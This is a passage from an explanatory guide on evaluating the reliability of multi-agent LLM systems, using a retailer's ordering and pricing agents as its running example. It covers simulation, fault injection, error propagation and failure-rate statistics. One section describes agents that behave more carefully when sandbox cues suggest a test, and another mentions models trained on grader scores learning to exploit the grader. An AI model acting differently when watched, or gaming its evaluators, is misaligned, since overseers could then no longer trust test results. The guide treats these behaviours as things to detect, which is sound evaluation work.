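| Full use | The whole product range | Continued monitoring, and a return to the sandbox when the agents change |

A discrepancy between the sandbox and the simulation needs explaining even if the agents fail less often in the sandbox, because the past data may contain no surge.

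### What supervision can hide in a pilot

People usually supervise a pilot more closely than they do the finished system, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can mask coordination problems. A manager who approves both orders and prices knows about the delivery and the price rise. If she mentions the delivery to the pricing agent, she passes on information that the agents don't share with each other, and the pilot makes money.

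The shop's accounts won't show how much the human reviewer contributed. Suppose she reviews 200 of the agents' proposed orders and changes 12, and the shop loses nothing. Without her, up to 6% of the orders might have gone wrong. The shop should save each proposal before she changes it and run the original in the sandbox. It can also gradually stop requiring her approval, starting with small orders, and check whether losses rise.

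Supervised runs also tend to be short. Ma and colleagues cite a finding that almost half of multi-agent applications run for fewer than five steps before asking a person to check the work. A misunderstanding that builds up over fifty steps would be unlikely to appear in a pilot with such short runs.

The manager who approves orders needs testing too. In their 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests for approval and comparing how many reviewers catch when they have plenty of time with how many they catch under the normal workload. If the manager catches nine in ten planted errors at five orders a day but only four in ten at a hundred, the pilot's good results won't carry over to full use.

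### What a simulation has to contain

A simulation of this kind runs the real agents in a virtual environment. According to Reid and colleagues, it consists of the environment, the agents, the infrastructure and the controls. For the shop, the environment includes late deliveries and customers who respond to prices. The agents need the same models, instructions, tools and memory as in real use. The infrastructure carries their messages and stores their shared data, and the controls include any spending limits and approvals.

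The simulation also has to run over time, because an agent's behavior depends on earlier messages and events. An ordering agent that has just run out of stock twice may respond to a forecast differently from one that has not. Testers can't detect this difference by sending each agent separate questions.

Simplifying a simulation makes it cheaper, but each simplification can hide a type of failure:

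- Testing one agent alone can't reveal a blind spot that it shares with the others.
- A pricing agent with two tools will probably find the delivery lookup, but that is weak evidence that it would pick the same tool out of forty.
- A run of one simulated month ends before the agents have had time to adjust to one another.
- If the forecasting agent receives its figures in a neat table, it never has to read 10.5K off a chart.
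- Simple games with fixed rules leave out most of what makes a dispute over a real budget difficult.

Even a detailed simulation depends on values that someone has to choose. In the shop example, the shop has 400 consoles that cost it $90 each, so it needs to sell 103 at $350 to cover its costs, but only 100 people would buy one at that price. If the simulation's designer guesses that 250 people would buy, the same clash between ordering and pricing produces a simulated profit of $51,500, and the system passes the test. The designer can't check this guess against past sales if the shop has never charged $350. Running the simulation a thousand more times wouldn't help either, because every run would use the same guess.

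The best check on a simulation is to compare its results with what the same system does in use. The 2026 follow-up by Reid and colleagues describes a wide gap between what developers evaluate before deployment and what happens afterward, and describes data on real failures as scarce, partly because companies worry about their reputations. The retailer can make its own comparison by writing down, before the pilot, how often it expects each kind of failure. If the pilot then produces a kind of failure that never occurred in the simulation, the simulation probably left something out, and its failure rates need a generous margin.

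### Introducing faults on purpose

Some failures are so rare that ordinary test runs may never produce them. With *fault injection*, testers deliberately introduce an error and observe how the system responds. Common agent tests rarely do this. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six earlier benchmarks, of which five inject no faults and one does so only partially.

Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults where information passes from one part of the system to another, including handoffs, memory and tools. The testers should write down the response they want before the run, so that they can't excuse a bad one afterwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a general list of faults and expected responses. A list for the shop might include these:

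| Where | Injected fault | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The forecast arrives without the price it assumes | The ordering agent asks for the price | It assumes $100 and orders 300 consoles |
| Memory | A note wrongly records that a delivery was cancelled | The ordering agent checks the supplier's records | It orders the same consoles again |
| Tool | The delivery lookup fails and returns an empty list | The pricing agent reports the problem and leaves the price alone | It concludes that nothing is on the way and charges $350 |

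Existing software covers some of these places better than others. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, but its developers are still working on memory faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) concentrates on tools whose responses have wrong content, bad timing or the wrong format.

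Testers also have to decide how long a fault lasts. An agent can get past a brief fault by repeating the call, so passing that test shows only that it can retry. A lasting fault forces it to find another source or stop. The testbed in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) therefore breaks the first matching tool call and then follows a set rule for later calls.

Several faults can also occur at once. *MA-Mesh* (2026) combines crashed agents, garbled instructions and corrupted messages, but it selects faults independently for each agent. This will rarely make all the agents that share a model fail together, so a tester has to inject the same fault into all of them to test that case.

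### Scoring what happens next

A system *contains* a fault if the error goes no further than the part that received it. It *amplifies* the fault if the consequences grow as other agents act on the error. It *recovers* if the error spreads but the agents later correct it. One simple score for numerical errors compares a faulted run with a clean one:

$$A = \frac{(x_{\text{fault}} - x_{\text{clean}})\,/\,x_{\text{clean}}}{e}$$

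Here $x$ is a later quantity, such as the order size, and $e$ is the relative size of the injected error. Suppose the shop normally orders 300 consoles and the tester inflates the forecast by 20%. If the order stays at 300, $A$ is 0 and the system has contained the error. An order of 360 gives a score of 1, so the ordering agent has passed the error on unchanged. An order of 450 gives 2.5, because a 20% error has become a 50% error. Both quantities should be averages over repeated runs.

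The score should also take time into account, because a system can recover from an error. If the ordering agent buys 450 consoles and cancels 150 the next morning, the system has recovered, though there may be a cancellation fee. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring the total cost of an injected error in dollars and how long a human manager takes to trace the resulting problem back to that error.

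Clean runs also help detect agents that contain errors only because they reject correct inputs too. For example, an ordering agent that rejects every forecast contains every forecasting error, but the shop soon runs out of stock.

### How many errors do later agents fix?

Testers can also learn from errors that agents make on their own. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) followed multiple-choice questions through a planner, an executor and a critic. The planner proposed an answer, the executor saw that answer while solving the problem, and the critic could revise the result. The study used eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have all been superseded.

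Reid and colleagues cite this study in their 2026 follow-up as evidence that later agents correct "only a small fraction of upstream errors". Barrak's published repair rates do look small, at between 1% and 10%. But they seem to be shares of all runs, including those in which there was nothing to repair. They also match whole numbers of runs on just one of the three tests, the exam questions in AGIEval, although the paper presents them as totals for all three. Converting them back into counts gives this picture of the 2,104 AGIEval runs:

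| Stage | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 78 | 19 | 228 |

The last number matches the final accuracies Barrak reports separately, so the reconstruction is probably right. Each later agent fixed about 27% of the wrong answers it received, and together the two reduced the number of wrong answers by 40%. On the logic questions in LogiQA, the number fell by only about a tenth, so "a small fraction" is fair for LogiQA but not for the other test.

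Most of the remaining errors began with the planner. On AGIEval, the planner's first answer was already wrong in at least 198 of the 228 cases where the final answer was wrong. This supports Barrak's conclusion that the planner's accuracy matters most, though the "plan" here was a complete answer.

Real pipelines may correct fewer errors than Barrak's, where the executor and critic both received the original question and could solve it from scratch. The shop's ordering agent receives a forecast without the chart behind it. It might notice that 105K is implausible, but it couldn't find the correct figure without asking.

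### What happens when messages go wrong

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into messages between agents on a much larger scale. They used 100 tasks from online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work, and tested three models in three layouts. In the sequential layout, a worker's evidence passed through a verifier to the agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor checked the evidence and made the decision. The flat layout was like the sequential one, but a second copy of the worker's evidence went straight to the final agent.

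Researchers used software that deleted, delayed, shortened, corrupted or replaced messages, then checked that each fault had reached its target. Of 15,882 runs with a confirmed fault, 80.2% failed. Two features of the design affect how to interpret that figure.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on which layouts are tested. With a fault, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. Testing only the last two would have given a failure rate of about 97%. The flat layout did better mainly because the software copied the evidence for the second path before injecting the fault, which left one path intact. In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues damaged both paths, and all 18 flat runs failed.

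Some tasks would also have failed without a fault. The researchers therefore paired each faulted run with a clean run of the same task and calculated

$$L = \frac{\text{faulted runs that failed although the clean run succeeded}}{\text{faulted runs whose clean run succeeded}}$$

This loss was about 97% for the sequential and hierarchical layouts and between 37% and 62% for the flat layout, depending on the model. Even a harmless fault would usually give a loss above zero, because agents that succeed once may fail the next time. Running the clean version twice shows how much loss to expect from chance.

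The damage depended heavily on which message went missing. These are the success rates for the website administration tasks with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, after the software deleted a message:

| Layout | Request to the worker | Tool result | Evidence for the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

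The worker could often look up a lost tool result again. In the two layouts without a second path, the worker later received another copy of the table it needed in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another copy all failed. By the time the evidence went missing, the worker had stopped using its tools, so it could not retrieve it again. A tester who injected faults only into tool results would have concluded that these systems were fairly robust.

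Among the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, and the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. However, the study sometimes required the right evidence as well as the right answer. In one example, a run with a correct final answer counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence had disappeared. This standard is sensible for tasks such as insurance claims, but may be too strict for tasks such as restaurant bookings.

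A successful result can also hide an error. In a smaller test of the flat layout, every faulted run succeeded, yet in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The second path had made up for the error without anyone noticing. If that path later broke, the system would start to fail, so testers should score the intermediate steps as well as the result.

### When a small change makes old results unreliable

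Reid and colleagues write that after a change to an agent's instructions or tools, "one is effectively testing a different agent". Barrak's results include an example. On a set of programming questions, Claude scored 54% when it answered alone. When it was the planner in the version of the pipeline with structured handoffs, 96% of its first answers were right before any other agent received them. Barrak credits the structured handoffs with raising the accuracy of an all-Claude pipeline from 61% to 98%. Most of that gain appeared before the first handoff, so it probably came from the planner's instructions or the required answer format.

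Changing the model can matter as much. When Zhou and colleagues deleted a tool result in the sequential layout, a small Qwen model still completed 76% of the administration tasks, while a larger and newer one completed 35%. Each figure covers only the tasks that model could do without the fault, so the two sets of tasks differ somewhat. A company that upgraded its model and repeated only the tests without faults could easily miss such a drop.

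A new tool can change behaviour even if no agent needs it, because it adds text to the model's input and gives the agent another option at every step. If the shop adds a tool for issuing discounts, the pricing agent may use it to clear stock that the ordering agent then replaces.

To find out how much wording matters, testers can rewrite an agent's instructions several times without changing their meaning and run the whole system with each version. Suppose they try eight versions, with 50 runs each, and 10% of all the runs fail. If wording made no difference, the failure rate for one version would have a standard deviation of

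$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{50}} \approx 0.042$$

or about four percentage points. Rates between 2% and 18% could then easily be chance. A version that failed in 15 of its 50 runs, or 30%, would be hard to explain that way, and the testers should run it again to confirm. If harmless rewording can triple the failure rate, the result for the chosen wording is valid only until somebody edits it.

Tests also need to vary the inputs. For the misread chart, Reid and colleagues suggest giving the forecasting agent the same number as "105K", "105,000", "105 000" and "105.000,00" and comparing the error rates.

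### When the test itself affects the result

A sandbox can differ from real use in ways that its designers don't notice. The customers may all have names like "Test User 4", the suppliers may reply within a second, and every price may be a round number. If the model associates such clues with tests, the agents may check their work more carefully in the sandbox than in real use, even without any intention to deceive.

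Testers can measure the effect by running the same scenario in two versions, one with the clues and one with realistic names, delays and prices. If the agents look up deliveries in 95% of the artificial runs and 70% of the realistic ones, the 70% figure is the better guide to real use. Testers can also search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but finding none doesn't show that the clues had no effect. Comparing the two versions also can't rule out the effect of a clue that both share. As another check, the retailer can replay real cases from the pilot in the sandbox and see whether the agents still do the same things.

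A system can also become too well adapted to a test over time. Reid and colleagues warn that training a model on a grader's scores rewards behaviour that exploits the grader's weaknesses. Developers create a similar problem if they keep adjusting the instructions until the agents pass the same 50 scenarios. A simple precaution is to keep some scenarios back until the end and not adjust the agents to those as well.

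### Boundaries, adaptation and cost

The first of three open difficulties in the 2026 follow-up is deciding which agents belong to the system. Agents and the links between them may change during use. An outside agent can also join without the retailer's knowledge, for example if a supplier starts using one to answer the ordering agent's emails. The retailer can put a stand-in for the supplier's agent in its sandbox, but has to guess how the real one behaves.

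Agents also adapt to one another and to their shared environment, so a result from the first week may not hold in the tenth. If the ordering agent's memory fills up with notes about sudden price rises, the agent may order less, which leads the pricing agent to raise prices again. Testers can divide a long run into periods and compare their failure rates. If the rate is still changing at the end, the run was too short to show where the rate will settle. One long run also shows only one way the agents might adapt, so testers need several.

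The number of fault combinations to test also grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can either work normally or have one of four faults, three agents have $5^3 = 125$ combinations, and ten have almost ten million. Testing only single faults and pairs of faults reduces the ten-agent total to 760, but running each 30 times still takes 22,800 runs and misses every failure that requires three or more faults at once.

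A larger budget would allow more combinations to be tested, but nobody could say what share of the system's possible behaviour those tests covered. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a tool for testing multi-agent systems, found no existing work that formally defines the full range of such a system's behaviour. Even the intended behaviour may be hard to determine, because developers scatter descriptions of it across prompts, code comments and configuration files.

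As Reid and colleagues describe, risk assessors often refuse to approve a system whose behaviour they can't characterise, and companies usually respond by restricting what the agents may do. These restrictions make the system less useful, but they also make the tests more relevant. A simulation with only four tools is a poor guide to how agents will behave with forty, but a much better guide if the retailer deploys them with the same four.

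## Estimating how likely a failure is

Suppose the retailer limits its agents to four tools, runs the whole system 300 times in the sandbox and sees no large loss. The true failure rate is probably not zero, and a rate of one in 1,000 would still most likely produce a clean test. But a clean test does make high failure rates implausible, and we can calculate a rough upper limit with simple arithmetic.

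### What a clean test rules out

If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

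The 3 rises to about 4.7 if one run fails, 6.3 if two fail and 7.8 if three fail. One failure in 300 runs therefore gives an upper bound of 1.6%.

With an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, a shop that runs its agents 20 times a day could still have a failure every five days on average. Running enough tests to lower that bound to one in 10,000 would cost $15,000 at 50 cents a run, and the shop would have to pay again after each significant change to the agents. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues therefore prefer adversarial tests and deliberate interventions to many repetitions under normal conditions.

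The rule also requires testers to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and a team keeps testing until it gets 300 clean runs in a row. It has about an 80% chance of getting them within 3,000 runs. If it then reports only the clean streak, it will claim a bound that the full record contradicts.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a test that a team can stop at any time. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that each run will succeed, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were exactly the required minimum, say 99%. If the rate were 99%, the chance of ever reaching $20 would be at most one in 20, so reaching $20 at any point is good evidence that the system does better than 99%.

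A tester who stakes the whole pot on each run needs 299 clean runs, which matches the rule of three, but loses everything at the first failure. A tester who stakes half the pot each time needs about 595 clean runs, but a failure only halves the pot and adds about 138 clean runs to the number needed. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 tests of a system that was exactly at the required minimum, using six different stakes. Their software wrongly certified the system in at most 4.7% of tests.

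### Running the same tasks again

Many tests repeat a small set of tasks, and an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The *within-task correlation* $\rho$ measures this tendency. It is 0 if one run of a task says nothing about the next, and 1 if a task always ends the same way. An assessor can estimate it from failures that are common enough to count. If $p$ is the overall failure rate and $r$ is the failure rate when agents repeat a task they have just failed, then

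$$\rho = \frac{r - p}{1 - p}$$

With an overall rate of 10% and a repeat rate of 55%, $\rho$ is 0.5.

Suppose testers run 50 tasks 20 times each. The 1,000 runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1 + (20-1) \times 0.5} \approx 95$$

independent ones. If all of them succeed, the bound is 3/95, or 3.2%, and not the 0.3% that the raw count suggests.

This correlation could arise if a few tasks fail half the time and the rest never fail. Twenty runs of a bad task would almost certainly include a failure, so a clean test mostly shows that none of the 50 tasks was bad. By the rule of three, up to 6% of all tasks could still be bad, which would make 3% of runs fail. The formula is only an approximation. If failure rates vary more smoothly between tasks (following a beta distribution), the same correlation gives a bound of about 1.7%.

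Repeating these 50 tasks more times barely helps, because the results will never be worth more than 100 independent runs, whereas running 1,000 different tasks once each would lower the bound to 0.3%. If nothing fails, the data also contain no information about $\rho$. The cautious choice is then to count tasks instead of runs, which gives a bound of 3/50, or 6%.

The difference can be large in practice. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested agents that read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for a substance. They ran each of three models ten times on each of nine substances. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, failed all ten runs on three substances and none on the other six. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed seven times, all on one substance.

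GPT-5-mini never failed in 90 runs. Treating those runs as independent, Tunctürk and colleagues put its failure rate between 0.05% and 3.6%. When they counted substances instead, the upper end rose to 33.5%. Their ranges come from varying the starting assumptions of a statistical model, so they aren't confidence bounds, but the rule of three gives much the same picture: 3/90 is 3.3% and 3/9 is 33%. (For so few cases the rule is rough, and the exact bound is 28%.)

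Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided the problem by generating a separate task for each run. They checked whether failures came in streaks and found little sign of it. In the worst case, 1,000 runs provided as much information as about 870 independent ones.

### Which tasks the shop will face

A failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If surges in demand occur on 2% of days, 300 randomly chosen days contain about six of them, and six clean surges rule out very little. The retailer learns more by testing surges and ordinary days separately and then weighting the results by how common each is:

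$$\theta = \sum_k w_k \theta_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of days of type $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the failure rate on those days. Suppose 30 of 300 surge runs fail and none of 300 ordinary runs do. Pooling all 600 runs gives a failure rate of 5%, but the weighted estimate is 0.2% if surges occur on 2% of days. If surges became five times as common, the estimate would rise to 1% without any change in the agents.

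The weights are uncertain too. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single hazard statement. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range for their system's failure rate widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They also acknowledge that their categories are hard to use in practice, because nobody knows how many hazard statements a substance has until someone looks it up. A company needs categories that it can recognise from the request itself.

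### Why multiplying error rates goes wrong

Testing each agent separately is cheaper than testing the whole system, so it is tempting to multiply the agents' error rates. This is correct only if their failures are independent. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) has an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time, using a correlation measured between real steps:

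| | Independent steps | Correlated steps |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |

In a chain, where one failed step makes the whole run fail, correlation makes the run slightly less likely to fail because more of the failures occur in the same runs. If the second step is a backup for the first, correlation makes the pair nearly seven times as likely to fail.

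Now take three agents that check orders for errors, each of which misses 10%. If their misses are independent, all three miss $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. A *common-cause failure* happens when several components fail together for one shared reason, such as the same underlying model. Engineers often describe it with a *beta factor*, $\beta$, the share of each component's failures that come from the shared cause. If $q$ is the miss rate of one checker and $c = \beta q$, all three miss an error with probability

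$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{q-c}{1-c}\right)^3$$

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers three separate misses that happen to coincide. Adding checkers shrinks only the second term:

| Share of misses with a common cause | All three miss | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 46% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

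Typical beta factors for well-designed redundant equipment are around 1% to 10%, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). Beta factors for language models may be much higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine LLM judges was 0.39. The formula for repeated tasks also applies to these judges and gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39) \approx 2.2$, so the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) converts this result into a beta factor of about 46%, assuming that each reviewer misses 10% of errors.

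I would treat the 46% as an illustration, because some of those 51 items may have had a wrong answer key. Very hard items have a similar effect. Suppose one order in ten is confusing, and each checker misses 64% of the errors in those orders and 4% of the errors in the rest. Each checker still misses 10% of errors on average. Even if the checkers err independently on any given order, all three miss 2.6% of errors, which is 26 times the 0.1% that multiplication predicts.

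### Wrong together and wrong in the same way

The best-known figure on shared errors measures something else. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. Whenever two models were both wrong, they checked whether both had picked the same wrong answer:

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
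|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Gradient Institute attaches the 60% to the whole study, but it belongs only to the 71 models on HELM.

Using 60% as the beta factor would be a mistake, because the figure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't include how often that happens. If two models each miss 10% of questions independently, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If every question has just one tempting wrong answer, they will give the same answer each time both are wrong, so the same-answer rate will be 100% even though the models have no common cause of failure.

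Real data also show that models can often make the same mistakes yet rarely all fail at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so all 15 failed on only 1.6%.

The relevant figure depends on how the system combines its agents' decisions. If one objection is enough to stop an order, the assessor needs the rate at which all the checkers miss the same error. If the majority decides, wrong votes are more likely to produce a wrong result when they fall on the same option. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

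Another result from Kim and colleagues is a little more useful to an assessor. On HELM questions that at least one of two models got wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. Dividing this by 60%, the rate at which two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, suggests very roughly that both were wrong on 40% of these questions. If two models each missed 30% of all questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 18% of the questions that at least one missed. But this comparison can't distinguish a shared flaw from hard questions.

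Using models from different companies offers some protection against shared mistakes, but it is limited. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies. In their study, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

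### Errors that travel from one agent to the next

Agents that pass work to one another can also fail together because one misleads the next. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two copies of a small Mistral model in sequence. The first copy failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

The paper attributes this mainly to the shared model. The association was weaker when the two agents used different models, but still strong. With models from different companies, both agents still failed on about 33% of tasks.

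Another of their tests suggests that much of the association comes from the first model passing bad work to the second. When Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, went first, it failed on 1.7% of tasks. The Mistral model that followed it failed on 5.9%, down from 37.2%. In all 33 cases where Grok failed, the Mistral model failed too.

Two agents may fail on the same task because they share a blind spot, which using a different model for one of them might fix, or because the first gave the second a bad handoff, which calls for a check between them. To tell these causes apart, testers can take the tasks on which the first agent failed, give the second agent a correct handoff and see whether it still fails.

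#### Limits without assuming independence

Individual failure rates limit the combined rate even when an assessor knows nothing about how failures overlap. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors, between 0% and 10% of errors get past all three. A chain of four agents that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds between 80% and 95% of the time. Multiplying the four success rates gives 81%, which is close to the worst case. If each agent succeeds only 75% of the time, the lower limit is zero, which is no use.

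Recording which agents succeed together narrows the range. For four agents on 717 tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues used data on individual agents and pairs to show with 95% confidence that all four succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding data on groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.2%. But they had also run all four agents together, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Counting those tasks gives a lower bound of about 50%. Their method is therefore useful when agents have never run as a complete group, but otherwise it is better to measure the group directly.

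Using a standard statistical model to fill the gap can be worse than leaving it open. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates fitted such a model perfectly. All three agents succeeded together 33.0% of the time, but the model implied 39.2%. The model's lower bound on this rate should have been valid in 95% of tests, but it was valid in 36% with 250 runs and 1% with 2,000 runs. Validity fell because the extra data made the bound more precise around the wrong value.

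### Voting can fail too

When several agents vote, the software that counts the votes is another component that can fail. Tunctürk and colleagues write the failure rate of the whole group as

$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = v + (1-v)\,\Phi$$

where $v$ is the chance that the voting software fails and $\Phi$ is the chance that at least two of the three agents do. However many agents a company adds, the result can't fall below $v$. These are their estimates for the hazard statements, counting each run as independent:

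| Setup | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Middle agent alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Vote, with voting software that fails 0.1% of the time | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, with voting software that fails 5% of the time | 8.3–10.8% |

Voting protects against picking a bad agent, but here the best agent alone looks at least as good.

The actual votes failed less often than estimated, only once in 90. In that run, a server error had removed one agent's answer, so the fallback rule required the other two to agree, but one of them had left out a hazard statement. The calculation didn't include this rule. An assessor who calculates a system's reliability from its parts needs to include what the software does when a part is missing.

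The data were also too limited to show how far the agents' failures overlap. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same page in the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. But Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others, out of seven substances with several hazard statements. If one substance for Gemini and three for Qwen were picked at random from those seven, there would be no overlap four times in seven.

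### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test with no failures may still contain signs of what will happen at a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) looks for these signs in the probability that a given prompt produces a bad answer. The prompts most likely to produce bad answers cause most of the failures at scale, but a single attempt may not reveal them. Two prompts may both look safe after one attempt, even though one produces a bad answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion.

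The method estimates this probability for each test prompt and extrapolates from the ten highest. If $p$ is the probability for the worst prompt in a set, the method assumes that $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ drops from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000.

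Jones and colleagues used older Claude models to test forecasts about requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for such a large jump, but with a forecast of 1%, the true value could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

The method is harder to use on a group of agents. For a single answer, software can often read the probability of a given text directly from the model. For a whole run of the shop, testers would have to repeat each scenario many times, and a failure with a probability well below 0.5% would rarely appear in 200 repeats. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in real use.

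### Combining injected faults with field data

Fault injection shows how often a fault leads to a failure, but testers choose how often to inject one. To estimate the failure rate in use, the assessor also needs to know how often the fault occurs naturally. If $h$ is the share of faulty handoffs, $m$ the number of handoffs in a run and $f$ the share of faulty runs that fail, the failure rate from this cause is

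$$\left[1 - (1-h)^m\right] f$$

Suppose 0.5% of the shop's handoffs leave out a necessary detail, each run has six handoffs, and 40% of the runs with an injected omission fail. Then 3.0% of runs contain at least one omission, and about 1.2% of runs fail because of an omission.

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Omissions occur independently. If the forecasting agent leaves out the price either in all six handoffs or in none, only 0.5% of runs are affected, and at most 0.5% can fail from this cause.
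- Injected omissions do as much harm as natural ones. Testers may delete an entire message, while agents more often leave out a single number.
- All six handoffs matter equally. The deleted messages in the tests by Zhou and colleagues did very different amounts of damage, so it is safer to estimate $h$ and $f$ for each handoff and add up the results.
- The omission caused all the failures in the 40%. If 5% of clean runs fail as well, the omission accounts for only about 35 percentage points.
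- The field rate is right. Someone has to notice omissions in real handoffs to count them, and companies rarely have good data on this.

The estimate is also uncertain because both inputs are. If the 0.5% comes from ten omissions in 2,000 handoffs, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.24% and 0.92%. If the 40% comes from 100 injected faults, it could be between 30% and 50%. Combining the two low ends gives a failure rate of 0.4%, and the two high ends give 2.7%. If the assumptions hold, a fair summary would be "around 1%, and probably below 3%".

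The result covers only one kind of failure. A low number for missing details says nothing about misread charts.

### Safety factors

Simulations leave things out, so real failure rates may be higher than simulated ones. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate $p$ by a *safety factor* $n$. They advise a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex setting, but give no values. If one assessor picks 3 and another picks 10, they have no agreed way to decide which factor to use.

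The formula is unreliable when the simulated failure rate is high or zero. With a factor of 5, a system that fails in 30% of simulated runs gets an estimated failure rate of 150%, which is impossible. If a system never fails in simulation, the estimate is zero with any factor, even though the simulation may have missed the failure.

When no failures are observed, applying the factor to the upper bound on the failure rate avoids an estimate of zero. With a factor of 5, the result is 5% for 300 independent clean runs and 16% for the 50 repeated tasks. These figures reflect both the limited number of runs and the assessor's doubts about the simulation, though the factor of 5 is still a judgement.

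A pilot can help set the factor used to scale up simulated failure rates. Suppose misread charts affect 1% of simulated runs and 3% of pilot runs, while ignored messages affect 2% of simulated runs and 4% of pilot runs. The ratios are 3 and 2, so a factor of 3 or more would be reasonable for similar failures. The pilot needs enough failures to make the ratios meaningful, and its extra supervision may make the ratios too low.

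If a simulation wrongly lets the shop sell all its consoles at $350, the clash between ordering and pricing never causes a loss in the simulation, so multiplying the simulated losses by a correction factor cannot fix the error.

### When to report a number

A failure rate is defensible if the testers defined the failure beforehand, sampled tasks from a known mix, and ran enough different tasks on the system the company will use. They should give an upper bound as well as an estimate, and correct the count for any errors by an LLM judge. For example, if they find no missed delivery lookups in 300 different surge scenarios, they can report a rate below about 1% in scenarios like these. Saying "the shop is 99% safe" would not be defensible, because it leaves out the kind of failure and the conditions.

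Sometimes the evidence supports only a ranking of designs. If the sandbox contains far too many surges, the failure rates for two designs will both be wrong, but the retailer may still be able to tell which design is better. The ranking is most convincing when one design fails less often on both surge days and ordinary days, because it then holds for any mix of the two. If each design is better on one kind of day, the ranking depends on how common surges are.

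Even a ranking requires enough data. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted runs, the vote of three agents looked no better than the best agent and possibly worse. When they counted substances instead, the ranges overlapped so much (4.8% to 40.7% for the vote, 0.4% to 33.5% for the best agent) that they concluded they couldn't tell which was better.

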